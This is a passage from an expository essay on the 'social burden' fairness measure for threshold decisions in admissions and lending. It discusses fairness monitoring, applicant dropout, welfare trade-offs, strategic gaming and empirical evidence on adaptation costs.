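With the wider range, even a pointwise monitor could not reliably distinguish a value of 0.12 from one of 0.32 after 1,000 qualified applicants. Reducing the pointwise margin to 0.1 requires about 185 qualified applicants with the narrower range and about 5,600 with the wider one. A large university might receive 5,600 qualified applicants in a year, but a small college would need many years. Computing time is not an obstacle, since the program processes a whole class in far less than a second.

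If the monitor can't observe every relevant feature, it needs far more data. The 2025 paper includes a more general monitor for such cases and tests it on a lending simulation with hidden states. Reducing the margin from 1 to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations for a simple difference between groups and about a trillion for the usual version of demographic parity. Much of this data requirement comes from a very cautious assumption about how slowly the system settles down.

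### When the rule or the applicants change

The burden monitors also assume that the probabilities stay fixed. Henzinger and colleagues explain that this rules out a decision maker that changes over time, for instance through retraining. The college that raises its threshold every year breaks this assumption. If its four classes were of equal size, a monitor that averaged all the investments would report 0.102, although investment had reached 0.121 by the fourth year. The margin of error would not reflect this difference, because it covers only chance variation around fixed probabilities.

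In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) present another monitor that does allow change. They ran it on records from the gym's simulations. In the lending example, it tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores. It uses a "change function" that gives each event's effect on a group's average. If a repayment adds 1 point to the score of one person in a group of 1,000, the group's average rises by 0.001.

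Average credit scores and social burden can change independently, so a gap in one is not a gap in the other. If a borrower who already scores 90 repays and moves to 91, the average rises but nobody's burden changes. Burdens can also rise while every score stays the same, as happens when the bank raises its threshold. To track burden as well, the monitor would need data on the threshold, which applicants are qualified, and how far each qualified applicant is from acceptance.

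A simpler way to deal with change is to use only recent decisions. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool that can calculate probabilities over a recent period as well as over the whole history. Its new operators let users write measures such as equal true positive rates almost as they appear in a textbook. Social burden is an average cost rather than a probability, so users would have to build it from more basic operations, such as sums and counts. A shorter period also contains fewer applicants, which widens the margin of error. By the formula above, using only the most recent 25% of applicants would double that margin.

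### Combining the burdens of different years

Yearly burdens can mislead when combined, even if each one is exact. Srinivasan reports that equal true positive rates at every step of the lending simulation did not produce equal rates over the whole run. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the total.

The same thing happens with social burden. Suppose a college raises its threshold after the first year, and the burden goes from 0.2 to 0.6 for both of two groups. Group 1 has 90 qualified applicants in the first year and 10 in the second, and group 2 has 10 and then 90. Over both years, the average burden is

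- group 1: (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 100 = 0.24
- group 2: (10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.6) ÷ 100 = 0.56

The college imposed equal burdens on the two groups in each year, but the average qualified member of group 2 faced more than twice the burden because most of that group applied after the increase. Even if group 2's burdens were slightly lower than group 1's in both years, at 0.15 and 0.55, its average would be 0.51, still more than double group 1's.

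An auditor can use the yearly figures to check whether the college treats people who apply in the same year alike. The total shows what the average member of each group faced, including the effect of applying in a strict year. An auditor who reports only the total might accuse the college of treating the groups differently within a year, but with only the yearly figures, the auditor might miss that the increase fell mainly on one group. Reporting each year's burdens and number of qualified applicants lets readers make both comparisons.

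Repeat applicants cause another difficulty. Suppose the two priced-out applicants from the college with a threshold of 60 apply again the following year, alongside ten new applicants with the same scores as the first ten. The total burden is 3.9 + 2.7 = 6.6, and dividing by 12 gives 0.55. The burden seems to have risen from 0.39, although the threshold and the new applicants' scores are unchanged. The increase comes from counting the two rejected applicants again.

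Adding up one person's burdens over several years can also overstate what it would take for that person to be accepted every year. A borrower who stays 8 points short of a loan for three years has a burden of 0.4 each year, or 1.2 in total. But if the points last once earned, gaining 8 points in the first year, at a burden of 0.4, would have been enough for all three years. The total is right only if the borrower would have to earn the points again for each application.

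### When the worst-off stop applying

Applicants for whom a place is not worth the effort of reaching the threshold may also give up instead of reapplying. In the ten-applicant example, two applicants are in this position at a threshold of 60, with burdens of 1.2 and 1.5. If they stop applying, the total burden falls from 3.9 to 1.2 and the number of qualified applicants falls from ten to eight. Social burden therefore drops from 0.39 to 0.15, even though the college has not changed its threshold and no applicant is closer to a place.

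The share of qualified applicants who stay rejected after adaptation also falls, from 20 percent to zero, and the capped loss falls from 0.32 to 0.15. An auditor with records of only current applicants would conclude that the college had become much fairer. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from those who remain after others have dropped out.

Departures can also raise the average burden. If the applicants who score 75 and 70 leave instead, perhaps because a more prestigious college accepts them, the total burden of 3.9 is spread over eight people and the average rises to 0.49. If qualified applicants leave at random, the expected average stays about the same. An auditor can therefore learn little from a change in burden without knowing who left.

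Where applicants go also matters. Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025) point out in *MAFE* that real systems often have several interacting decision makers, while many studies of long-term fairness model only one. Suppose a second college, equally attractive to applicants, has a threshold of 45. The applicants who score 36 and 30 can get in there at costs of 0.45 and 0.75, so admission is now worth the cost to them. Everyone else qualifies for one of the two colleges without preparation. The average cost of getting into at least one college is therefore 0.12, although the first college's own burden is still 0.39 if all ten apply there.

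### A lending simulation with opting out

In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate a bank whose applicants can stop applying after unjust denials. They generated 4,000 artificial applicants for training and 1,000 for testing, drawn from two groups of about equal size, and ran the simulation for five steps. Each applicant is linked to 10 others, 8 from the same group and 2 from the other, and can see whether the bank accepted those 10.

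An applicant whom the bank has just denied leaves before the next step if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The applicant would have repaid, and the bank also denied the previous application.
- Among the applicant's contacts who are still applying, the bank denied a larger share of the applicant's own group than of the other group.
- The applicant would have defaulted, so the denial was correct.

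The last condition removes people from the pool for reasons unrelated to perceived unfairness, so the number who leave is not a count of the people the bank treated unjustly.

Dankloff and colleagues compare four versions of the bank. One aims only to predict repayment as accurately as possible. Each of the other three must also meet one fairness constraint: equal acceptance rates, equal true positive rates, or long-term counterfactual fairness, a causal condition under which a person's chance of approval at a later date must not depend on group membership. The researchers measure long-term unfairness by how far the groups' outcomes diverge as their features change over time, with 0 as perfectly fair.

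| Bank's constraint | Still applying, step 2 | Gap between groups, step 2 | Still applying, step 5 | Gap between groups, step 5 | Long-term unfairness, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 26.6 points | 15.0% | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Equal true positive rates | 79.1% | 4.2 points | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Equal acceptance rates | 75.5% | 9.4 points | 18.0% | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
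| Counterfactual fairness | 79.8% | 0.8 points | 24.2% | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

Without a constraint, the disadvantaged group left much faster. The groups were about equal in size, which implies that roughly 57 percent of the disadvantaged group and 84 percent of the other were still applying at step 2, and about 8 and 22 percent at step 5. The gap narrowed from 26.6 to 14 percentage points only because few people remained in either group. In relative terms it widened, since members of the disadvantaged group were about two thirds as likely as others to remain at step 2 and about a third as likely at step 5.

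By step 2 the bank had made only one decision about each person, so the large gap at that step must come from comparisons with contacts and from correct denials, not from repeated denials. The simulation therefore supports the claim that departures can distort measures of fairness more strongly than the claim that unjust denials in particular drive people away.

Equalizing acceptance rates reversed the gap, so the better-off group left faster. The constraints also made the bank less accurate. At step 5 its accuracy was 73.4 percent without a constraint and between 68.3 and 69.0 percent with one.

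Dankloff and colleagues repeated the simulation with no one leaving to see how departures affect the fairness measure. Long-term unfairness was higher in this run for both the bank without a constraint and the bank with equal true positive rates. With departures, both had looked fairer than they were because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out of the comparison. Even in that earlier run, however, the unconstrained bank's unfairness rose from 0.096 at step 1 to 0.244 at step 5. Departures raised measured unfairness from step 4 on for the bank with equal acceptance rates and made almost no difference for the bank with counterfactual fairness.

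Some of the rise is built into the simulation. Applicants' features go up by 1.0 per step in one group and by only 0.2 in the other, whatever the bank decides. The gap between the groups would therefore widen even if the bank treated them identically.

Dankloff and colleagues do not calculate social burden, but their exit rules would affect it directly. Qualified applicants leave only after a denial, so the ones who leave are those with burdens above zero. If the ten college applicants followed the rule of leaving after two unjust denials and none of them prepared, the five who score below 60 would all leave, and social burden would fall from 0.39 to zero by the third year.

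A simulation can prevent this by still including everyone who has left when it computes the average, using the score they had when they last applied. The college's burden would then stay at 0.39. A real college has a record of people who applied and gave up, but it would still need to estimate which of them were qualified. It has no record of people who were discouraged from ever applying.

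## Social burden and welfare

Economists judge whether a change makes people better off by adding up its gains and losses for everyone it affects. Social burden is a much narrower measure that leaves out what the institution gains, what happens to unqualified applicants, and any lasting benefit from preparing.

A lower social burden doesn't always benefit even qualified applicants. If the college with ten qualified applicants lowers its threshold from 100 to 96, social burden falls from 2.23 to 2.03. But the strongest applicant still needs 21 points, which would cost 1.05, more than the 1 that acceptance is worth, so nobody prepares and nobody gets in. A lower threshold can't hurt applicants under the standard model's assumptions that acceptance is always worth 1 and that nobody's costs go up. Both assumptions can fail in real decisions.

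### Gains to applicants and to the bank

In the bank example, applicants' chances of repaying range evenly from 0 to 1, and applicants will make up a shortfall of at most 0.25. An applicant's net gain is 1 for getting a loan, minus any spending.

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.625 | τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social burden | 0.167 | 0.326 | 0.563 |
| Part of it from priced-out applicants | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.417 |
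| Spending per applicant | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Spending per qualified applicant | 0.083 | 0.115 | 0.146 |
| Net gain per applicant | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Net gain per qualified applicant | 0.854 | 0.745 | 0.604 |
| Net gain per unqualified applicant | 0.396 | 0.255 | 0.146 |
| Accuracy after adaptation | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.750 |

Applicants spend the same in total at all three thresholds because the people who adapt always start within 0.25 of the threshold, and their number is the same at each one. A higher threshold moves this range up to where more applicants are qualified, so qualified people do more of the spending. Applicants' average net gain drops from 0.625 to 0.375 entirely because a quarter of them no longer get loans.

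Under the same change, social burden rises by 0.396, although qualified applicants lose only 0.25 on average. About 84 percent of the rise comes from qualified applicants who spend nothing because acceptance would cost them more than it is worth. Social burden excludes the loss to unqualified applicants, which also averages 0.25.

Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how much the bank values accuracy. Let V be the value to the bank of making a right decision instead of a wrong one, in units of what a loan is worth to an applicant. When the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.75, the bank gains 0.0625V per applicant and applicants lose 0.25 each, so their combined welfare rises only if V is above 4. If V is exactly 4, the best threshold is 0.625, and if V is 10, it is 0.70. For any V above 2, the best threshold is 0.75 − 1/(2V), which is always below the most accurate one. This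 supports the advice of Milli and colleagues to choose a threshold between the extremes, but an institution can't determine which one from social burden alone.

The calculation also treats a gain of 1 as equally valuable whoever receives it. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that minimizing a model's errors can be rewritten as maximizing a welfare sum with implied weights on individuals and groups. Social burden implicitly gives unqualified applicants a weight of zero. If the bank's sum also ignored their net gains, the move to 0.75 would be worthwhile for any V above 2.

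### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

Milli and colleagues deliberately left unqualified applicants out of the measure. They cite the lending model of Liu and colleagues, in which a loan can harm a borrower who defaults, and so consider it uncertain whether making loans easier to get helps these applicants.

In the earlier example of that model, repaying adds 5 points and defaulting subtracts 15, so a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above 75 percent. Of the bank's 300 applicants, 100 score 50, 100 score 58 and 100 score 70, with repayment chances of 40, 80 and 90 percent. At the bank's threshold of 60, the social burden is 0.13. Lowering the threshold to 58 cuts the burden to 0.08 and raises the new borrowers' scores by 1 point on average. Lowering it again to 50 cuts the burden to zero, but 60 of the next 100 borrowers default, and the average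 score among these 100 falls by 7 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that cares only about profit never lowers a group's average score, provided it lends only where the borrower's expected change in score is positive. They find this condition plausible because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when one repays. In this example, a bank that breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment meets the condition, but it refuses loans that would benefit applicants with chances between 75 and 80 percent. A lender that charged enough interest to break even at 50 percent would not meet the condition.

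Liu and colleagues show that requiring equal acceptance rates is particularly likely to lower the disadvantaged group's average score when that group is small, because the bank then meets the requirement mostly by lowering the group's threshold. They propose instead choosing the threshold that most improves the group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. This would reduce burden only as far as the loans still help the group, and it requires reliably predicting how loans affect borrowers.

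A stricter rule can also benefit applicants overall if default harms borrowers enough. Suppose that in the evenly spread population, a loan that ends in default leaves the borrower worse off by 0.6 instead of better off by 1. Borrowers don't foresee this, so they adapt as before. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 then makes unqualified applicants better off by 0.25 on average and qualified applicants worse off by the same amount. If the harm from default were any greater than 0.6, the stricter rule would benefit applicants as a whole, even though social burden would still more than triple.

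This is a good reason not to treat an unqualified applicant's burden as a harm, but a weaker reason to ignore unqualified applicants altogether, because they also spend money and effort. At a threshold of 0.5, they spend 0.167 each on average, twice as much as qualified applicants.

Acceptance can also help people who would at first fail. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) find that the same fairness constraint can narrow or widen long-run differences in qualification between groups, depending partly on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Acceptance may give people resources that help them become or remain qualified, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect, or it may reduce their motivation to do so.

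Accepting an applicant can also change the institution's later gains. A bank loses very little on average by lending to a borrower just below the break-even point, and a borrower who repays may be a safer customer next time. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, when a bank gives fairness little or no weight, a fairer rule than the one it ends up with would leave at least one side better off and neither worse off. They don't use social burden, but their result suggests that the trade-off between the two sides may weaken once loans have had time to change borrowers.

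More accurate lending decisions don't always benefit borrowers. Suppose a borrower has a 50 percent chance of repaying the next loan, and that this chance stays the same after a repayment but drops to 20 percent after a default. On average, taking the loan lowers the borrower's chance of repaying a later one to 35 percent. The bank's chance of making a wrong decision next time also falls from 50 to 35 percent, because rejecting a defaulter would be wrong only 20 percent of the time. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a bank can benefit from this kind of decline if it counts rejecting applicants who would have repaid as an error. A bank doesn't benefit from the decline if it counts only profits and losses on the loans it makes.

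They describe a similar problem with measures that count only wrongful rejections. If patients are refused a treatment and deteriorate until it would no longer work, they stop counting as "qualified" for it, and the measure improves. Social burden can fall for the same reason, as in the earlier example of the borrower who defaults.

### A subsidy that helps no applicant

Hu and colleagues prove that paying part of applicants' costs can leave some applicants in both groups worse off and none better off, although such a subsidy seems an obvious remedy when high costs keep qualified people out.

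In Hu and colleagues' main example, a college admits students from two equally large groups whose scores before preparation are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Students are qualified if their starting score is at least 0.4 in group 1 or 0.3 in group 2. Hu and colleagues stress that the different thresholds reflect social influences on scores, not a difference in ability. Preparation costs more for group 2.

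Without a subsidy, the college's best threshold is 0.398. At this threshold, the college admits exactly the qualified students in group 2, but also unqualified students in group 1 who start at 0.272 or above and can afford to prepare. A higher threshold would exclude those unqualified students, but also qualified students in group 2.

A subsidy reduces the college's loss from raising the threshold. The college now does best by paying 44 percent of group 2's costs and raising the threshold to 0.546, which sorts group 1 perfectly. In group 2, qualified students who start between 0.3 and 0.348 lose their places. Those who still get in by preparing pay more than before, despite the subsidy. For a student who starts at 0.35, the cost rises from 0.47 to 0.99. Students in group 1 must also prepare for the higher threshold, without a subsidy.

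Social burden does reflect this harm. With the cost formulas from the example, and counting only what students pay themselves, it rises from 0 to 0.12 in group 1 and from 0.07 to 0.21 in group 2. But an analyst who assumed the threshold would stay at 0.398 would have predicted a fall to 0.04 in group 2. Anyone using social burden to evaluate a subsidy therefore has to predict how the institution will respond.

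The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are typical. Hu and colleagues give two more examples and find that both groups can lose even when the college counts a wrongful rejection as twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance. They add that a college can avoid the problem by continuing to classify applicants as it did before the subsidy.

Hu and Chen show that tightening a fairness constraint that requires equal treatment between two groups can reduce the welfare of both. Always choosing the rule that treats groups more equally therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it benefits some people and harms nobody.

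### Preparation that improves applicants

In the cases discussed so far, preparing changes an applicant's score but not the chance of success. Milli and colleagues note that a burden on qualified applicants may be acceptable if the rule also leads unqualified people to improve. They cite *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018), which studies how to design rules that encourage useful effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) explains that people in that model always try to raise their score, while in other models they only try to pass.

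The difference matters for a threshold, because only people who fall short of it but could realistically reach it have a reason to improve. A stricter threshold can therefore produce less improvement. Suppose everyone who adapts in the evenly spread population becomes able to repay. A threshold of 0.5 then turns 15.6 percent of all applicants from unqualified to qualified, while a threshold of 0.75 does so for only 9.4 percent, because more of the people who adapt were already qualified. In this case, the higher threshold increases the burden and reduces the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

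*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) reaches the opposite result by letting applicants choose between gaming the score and improving their qualifications. Gaming takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score more and always makes the applicant qualified. If improvement doesn't take too much effort, applicants just below the threshold game, those further below improve, and those furthest away do nothing. Raising the threshold prevents more unqualified applicants from being accepted through gaming, which gives them a reason to improve instead.

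Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under fairly restrictive conditions, a firm that anticipates applicants' efforts to improve or to game its rule sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. More applicants then improve, whether or not they were already qualified, and fewer unqualified applicants game the rule. However, more qualified applicants game it, and Alhanouti and Naghizadeh equate this with the rise in social burden that Milli and colleagues described.

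In simulations with credit scores, this conflict sometimes disappeared. When most applicants in a group were unqualified, the firm that anticipated applicants' responses set a lower threshold than the firm that didn't. Qualified applicants had to do less to be accepted, and a larger number of unqualified applicants improved.

The simulations probably exaggerate how much applicants can improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that genuine improvement typically adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, while gaming adds 7 to 45. In the simulation, which scores applicants from 0 to 1, improvement adds 0.45 to 0.85 for an unqualified applicant. On a credit score that runs from 300 to 850, 45 to 85 points is about 8 to 15 percent of the range, so the simulated effect appears to be more than five times too large. The results illustrate how a higher threshold could encourage improvement, but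 not how much burden a real lender could justify this way.

They also find that when a firm reduces the disadvantaged group's burden by lowering that group's threshold to equalize acceptance rates or true positive rates, fewer people in the group have a reason to improve. The effect is worse if the firm ignores how applicants will respond.

### Preparation that only sorts applicants

If preparation doesn't improve applicants, its only possible benefit is helping the institution tell them apart. Michael Spence studied this problem in his work on job-market signaling. In the simplest version of his model, education doesn't make workers more productive, but it is easier for able workers to get. Employers can therefore use it to identify able workers, who get an education just to distinguish themselves.

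Something similar happens at the college where the students who go on to graduate are exactly those who would score 60 or more without preparation. With a threshold of 80, only these students can get in at a cost they are willing to bear. If their scores range evenly from 60 to 100, half of them have to prepare, at an average cost of 0.5, and social burden is 0.25. If nobody could prepare, a threshold of 60 would admit the same students at no cost to them. The cost of preparing doesn't keep any qualified student out, so the whole burden is cost that students actually incur, and all of it is wasted compared with a world without preparation. Hu and colleagues likewise prove that in some cases the institution and both groups of applicants would prefer a world in which nobody could change their features.

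Lowering the threshold to 60 would not work, because the college would then admit students who will drop out. It could instead rely more on features that are hard to change. Or, as Milli and colleagues suggest, it could drop a feature that places a heavy burden on applicants and adds little accuracy. They give the example of universities that stop requiring standardized test scores.

Some costs to an applicant are not costs to society. For example, some people pay to be added to a stranger's credit card account so that its good record raises their own score. The payment is a real burden on the applicant, but most of it is a transfer. A welfare sum would subtract it from the applicant's gain and add it to the account holder's, while social burden includes only the cost to the applicant.

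### When places are limited

In the settings discussed so far, accepting one applicant never prevents another from being accepted. Many colleges, however, have a fixed number of places, so they can't reduce social burden by accepting everyone who is qualified, and each applicant's preparation can raise the cutoff for the others.

In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) model a college that admits a fixed share of its applicants each year. Students see the previous year's cutoff and decide how much to prepare. The college then admits those with the highest new scores, which determines the next cutoff. In equilibrium, the new cutoff equals the one students prepared for.

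Suppose the college with ten qualified applicants has only five places. If nobody could prepare, it would admit those who score 75, 70, 65, 62 and 60. But the applicant who scores 56 is willing to prepare enough to reach 76, so the top five have to score just above that to keep their places. The college still admits the same five students, but they spend about 2.4 in total on preparation, which reduces their combined net gain from 5 to 2.6.

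The college wrongly rejects half of its qualified applicants in both cases, and no rule could do better with five places. Social burden still rises from 0.39 at a threshold of 60 to 1.03 at a threshold of 76. Part of this increase reflects real spending, but the average no longer describes something all ten applicants could do. Each applicant's burden is the cost of getting in if the cutoff and everyone else's score stay the same. If all the rejected applicants paid that cost, there still wouldn't be enough places.

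For the same reason, helping one applicant can hurt another. A grant that let the applicant who scores 56 prepare a little more would push someone else out. It might make admissions fairer, but the number of qualified students admitted would stay at five. Unequal costs can also decide who gets a place. If raising their score cost the applicant who scores 60 0.10 per point, the highest score worth reaching for them would be 70, and the applicant who scores 56 would get in instead.

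Sahoo and Wager find that the cutoff may never settle if students can control their scores too precisely. A student facing a cutoff that is slightly too high gives up, so a small change in the cutoff can cause a large change in preparation. Some randomness in scores makes students respond more gradually to the cutoff and allows it to stabilize. Social burden calculated from a single year could therefore reflect a temporarily high or low cutoff.

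Sahoo and Wager also simulated admissions to a college that could accept 30 percent of applicants, using data on 14,915 American students who were in eighth grade in 1988. One of the college's goals was to maximize the average number of months that students stayed enrolled, counting zero for those it rejected. This average was 5.95 months when the method for choosing the admissions rule took competition into account, and 5.10 when it considered only students' individual responses. The best rule favored richer students, whom Sahoo and Wager assumed could raise their grades more cheaply. Their measure of success doesn't subtract what students spend on preparation, so the college may have gained while applicants spent more.

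Drawing lots can reduce that cost. *Strategic Ranking* (2021) studies schools with limited places and finds that making admission more random can improve applicants' welfare. When a policy has only two levels of admission probability, the added randomness lowers the school's benefit, but policies with more levels may improve outcomes for both the school and applicants. If the college drew five of its ten qualified applicants at random, nobody would have a reason to prepare, and their combined net gain would return to 5. Social burden can't be used to measure this improvement because it is based on the lowest cost of getting accepted, and in a pure lottery no amount of preparation guarantees a place.

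## Whether the measure captures real harm to rejected applicants

Concluding from a high social burden that a rule seriously harms applicants requires five premises:

1. The label Y = 1 picks out the people whom the institution should have accepted.
2. The costs in the calculation match what adapting costs real people.
3. An applicant further from the threshold loses more.
4. It makes sense to average costs across people.
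5. Wrongful rejection does little harm beyond the cost of adapting.

### Whether the label identifies the right people

This premise is almost guaranteed to hold in a simulation, because the programmer assigns each applicant a chance of success. For real applicants, the best defense of the premise is that applicants and institutions both want repayment and graduation. If a bank turns away someone who would have repaid, the applicant loses a loan and the bank loses the interest.

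Institutions almost never find out what rejected applicants would have done. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes an experiment in which a South African lender did find out for some of them. The lender made small four-month loans to the working poor and rejected half of its new applicants. Loan officers sorted rejected applicants into "egregiously" and "marginally" uncreditworthy, and their computers then told them to approve a random selection of the marginal ones. The officers, who had a financial incentive to be cautious, made the loan in 53 percent of these cases.

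These loans appear to have been profitable, although much less so than the lender's usual ones. By its own standard, then, the lender had been rejecting people it should have accepted, as its senior managers had suspected.

However, a lender's profit and the label Y = 1 are different standards. The usual loan charged 11.75 percent of the original amount each month, or 47 percent over four months. If defaulters repaid nothing and the lender had no other costs, it would break even when 68 percent of borrowers repaid, because their charges (0.68 × 0.47) would roughly equal the 0.32 lost to defaults. It could therefore profit from ten similar applicants even if three defaulted. Only the other seven would count as qualified under social burden, although the lender can't tell the ten apart and would do best to accept them all.

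The label also depends on the terms of the loan. Someone who defaults on a loan at 200 percent annual interest, the rate this lender charged, might have repaid it at 30 percent, so the same person could be labeled qualified at one lender and unqualified at another.

The experiment also provides no evidence about the applicants whom the officers called egregiously uncreditworthy, because the computer never told officers to approve them. Institutions are least able to check the labels of applicants far below the threshold. Social burden is most sensitive to those labels, because these applicants contribute most to it. At the college with the threshold of 60, the applicants who score 36 and 30 account for 2.7 of the total burden of 3.9. If the applicant who scores 30 would not have graduated, social burden would be 0.27 instead of 0.39.

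### Whether the assumed costs match real ones

Milli and colleagues chose their cost per point rather than measuring it. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to see how burden changes as a single threshold rises, because the cost per point then just sets the scale. But claiming that the burden is serious requires a realistic figure.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimated such costs in an experiment in Kenya. The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of their phone use. It imitated the apps that Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers, but financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for their behavior instead. In some weeks, participants received the same amount whatever they did. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for one behavior,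 such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) per incoming call.

The researchers inferred a higher cost when people changed a behavior less for a given payment. In their model, changing a behavior by d units costs cd²/2, so someone who earns β per unit will change it by β/c. For outgoing calls, they estimated c at 0.48 cents. A payment of 2.4 cents per call would lead to five extra calls, which would earn the caller 12 cents at a cost of 6. Sending a text was far less costly, with a c of 0.03 cents. Receiving a call was more than twice as costly as making one.

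These results support one assumption in Milli and colleagues' work. Behaviors that were hard to change tended to be hard for everyone, and the easier a behavior was on average, the more people differed in how easily they changed it. We would expect this pattern if one person's costs were roughly another's multiplied by a constant, as in the theorem about groups with unequal costs. The differences between people were large, and those at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

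The estimates also helped predict what people would do. When participants saw the formula behind a standard prediction rule, the rule performed 23 percent worse, compared with 9.3 percent worse for a rule designed around the estimated costs.

But Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that people's responses in the experiment rose roughly in proportion to the payment, although they responded less to penalties than to rewards. This casts doubt on a fixed cost per point and fits a cost that grows with the square of the change.

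Suppose that costs at the college also grew this way, and that gaining 20 points still cost as much as a place is worth. At a threshold of 60, the five rejected applicants would have burdens of 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 1.44 and 2.25. Social burden would rise from 0.39 to 0.425, but the capped loss would fall from 0.32 to 0.256, because the three applicants who prepare would get in at lower cost. Changing the assumption about how costs grow can therefore make the same rule look worse by one measure and better by the other.

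Estimating costs from behavior also weakens Milli and colleagues' main argument for social burden, that it doesn't assume optimal responses. In the Kenyan estimates, a weak response counts as evidence of high cost, which is correct only if people respond optimally. By these estimates, lengthening one's average phone call by one second would cost more than $15,000. More likely, participants didn't know how to do this or didn't try. The estimation method is also designed to favor high costs. An auditor who took such a figure literally would report an enormous burden that doesn't reflect anyone's actual hardship.

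Asking people to guess the costs doesn't solve the problem. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a correlation of only 0.30 between the costs implied by these guesses and the measured costs. Across seven behaviors used in the prediction rules, the highest cost was about 1.5 times the lowest in the guesses, but about 100 times the lowest in the measurements.

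Evidence on SAT retaking shows that prices can be misleading too. Low-income students retake the test less often than others, even though waivers make two attempts free for them. An analyst who used the fee as the adaptation cost would conclude that these students face the lower burden.

Goodman and colleagues identify several obstacles besides the fee. Students can get a fee waiver only through a school counselor or an authorized community organization, and they found that 43 percent of students who reported a family income under $30,000 didn't use a waiver. Timing was the strongest predictor of retaking. For each month earlier that students first took the test, they were over 4 percentage points more likely to retake it. Over 40 percent of Black, Hispanic and Native American students first took it in 12th grade, when few opportunities to retake remain, compared with just over 20 percent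 of white and Asian students.

Some of the differences in retaking may not reflect costs. Students who score just below a multiple of 100 are more likely to retake than those who score at or just above it, by as much as 12 percentage points at the highest such score, even though missing a round number doesn't change the cost of another attempt. Goodman and colleagues suggest that students underestimate or undervalue the benefits of retaking. If so, a low retake rate among poor students partly reflects missing information, and an analyst who attributes it entirely to cost will overstate what retaking would require of them.

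### Whether loss grows with distance from the threshold

Someone thirty points short of a loan will probably need more money and time to qualify than someone two points short, so distance from the threshold is a reasonable guide to how hard a rejection is to reverse. But social burden also implies that people who just miss the threshold lose almost nothing, and the South African experiment is good evidence against that.

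An independent firm surveyed the applicants six to twelve months after the experiment began. Applicants the computer had selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry than those who stayed rejected. Because only 53 percent of the selected applicants got the loan, the effects on those who borrowed were almost twice as large as these average differences. The median loan was $127, about 40 percent of the median borrower's monthly income. The applicants who stayed rejected did not replace the loan by borrowing from someone else.

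All of these people were close to being approved. If an applicant is two points short and each point costs 0.05, the individual burden is 0.1, a tenth of what the loan is worth. But an applicant who doesn't make up those two points loses the whole loan. The lender rejected some people because it couldn't confirm their employment, which a letter from their employer could perhaps have fixed in some cases. An applicant who doesn't know a letter might help ends up without a loan, just like one with far too much debt.

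Karlan and Zinman found that applicants selected for loan approval were more optimistic about their prospects but also had more depression and stress. A summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, instead reports more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men. After 15 to 27 months, the selected applicants were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower. Karlan and Zinman take this as evidence that the loans hadn't trapped people in debt.

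The experiment can't show whether people further from the threshold lose more, because it excluded them. They might lose less, since more of them might default and end up worse off. The experiment does show that the burden can be low even when the loss is large, if people don't adapt.

Research on college enrollment also suggests that small differences near the margin can have large effects. Retaking the SAT has a small direct cost, but Goodman and colleagues estimate that it makes low-income students 30 percentage points more likely to enroll at a four-year college. Across all students, retaking led to attendance at colleges with graduation rates 6 percentage points higher. Goodman and colleagues expect this to raise earnings as well, citing Zimmerman (2014).

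These estimates may overstate the effect on less motivated students. The loss from a rejection also depends on the applicant's alternatives. Much of the benefit of retaking came from students who moved from two-year to four-year colleges, and enrollment at the most selective colleges didn't change. Two students who each fall two points short have the same individual burden, but one who misses a top college and attends a similar one may lose far less than one who misses the only four-year college they can afford.

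### Whether costs can be averaged

Any statistic about many people has to combine their results, and an average is easy to interpret. Measuring costs relative to the value of acceptance also partly accounts for money being worth more to the poor. For example, a $500 course might cost a poor student half of what a place is worth to them and a rich student a tenth, giving burdens of 0.5 and 0.1.

This adjustment disappears if the place also matters more to the poor student. Suppose losing $500 would hurt the poor student five times as much as the rich one, but a place would also benefit the poor student five times as much. Both would then have a burden of 0.1, even though the poor student would be hurt five times as much. This is realistic, since retaking the SAT raises four-year enrollment more for low-income students than for others.

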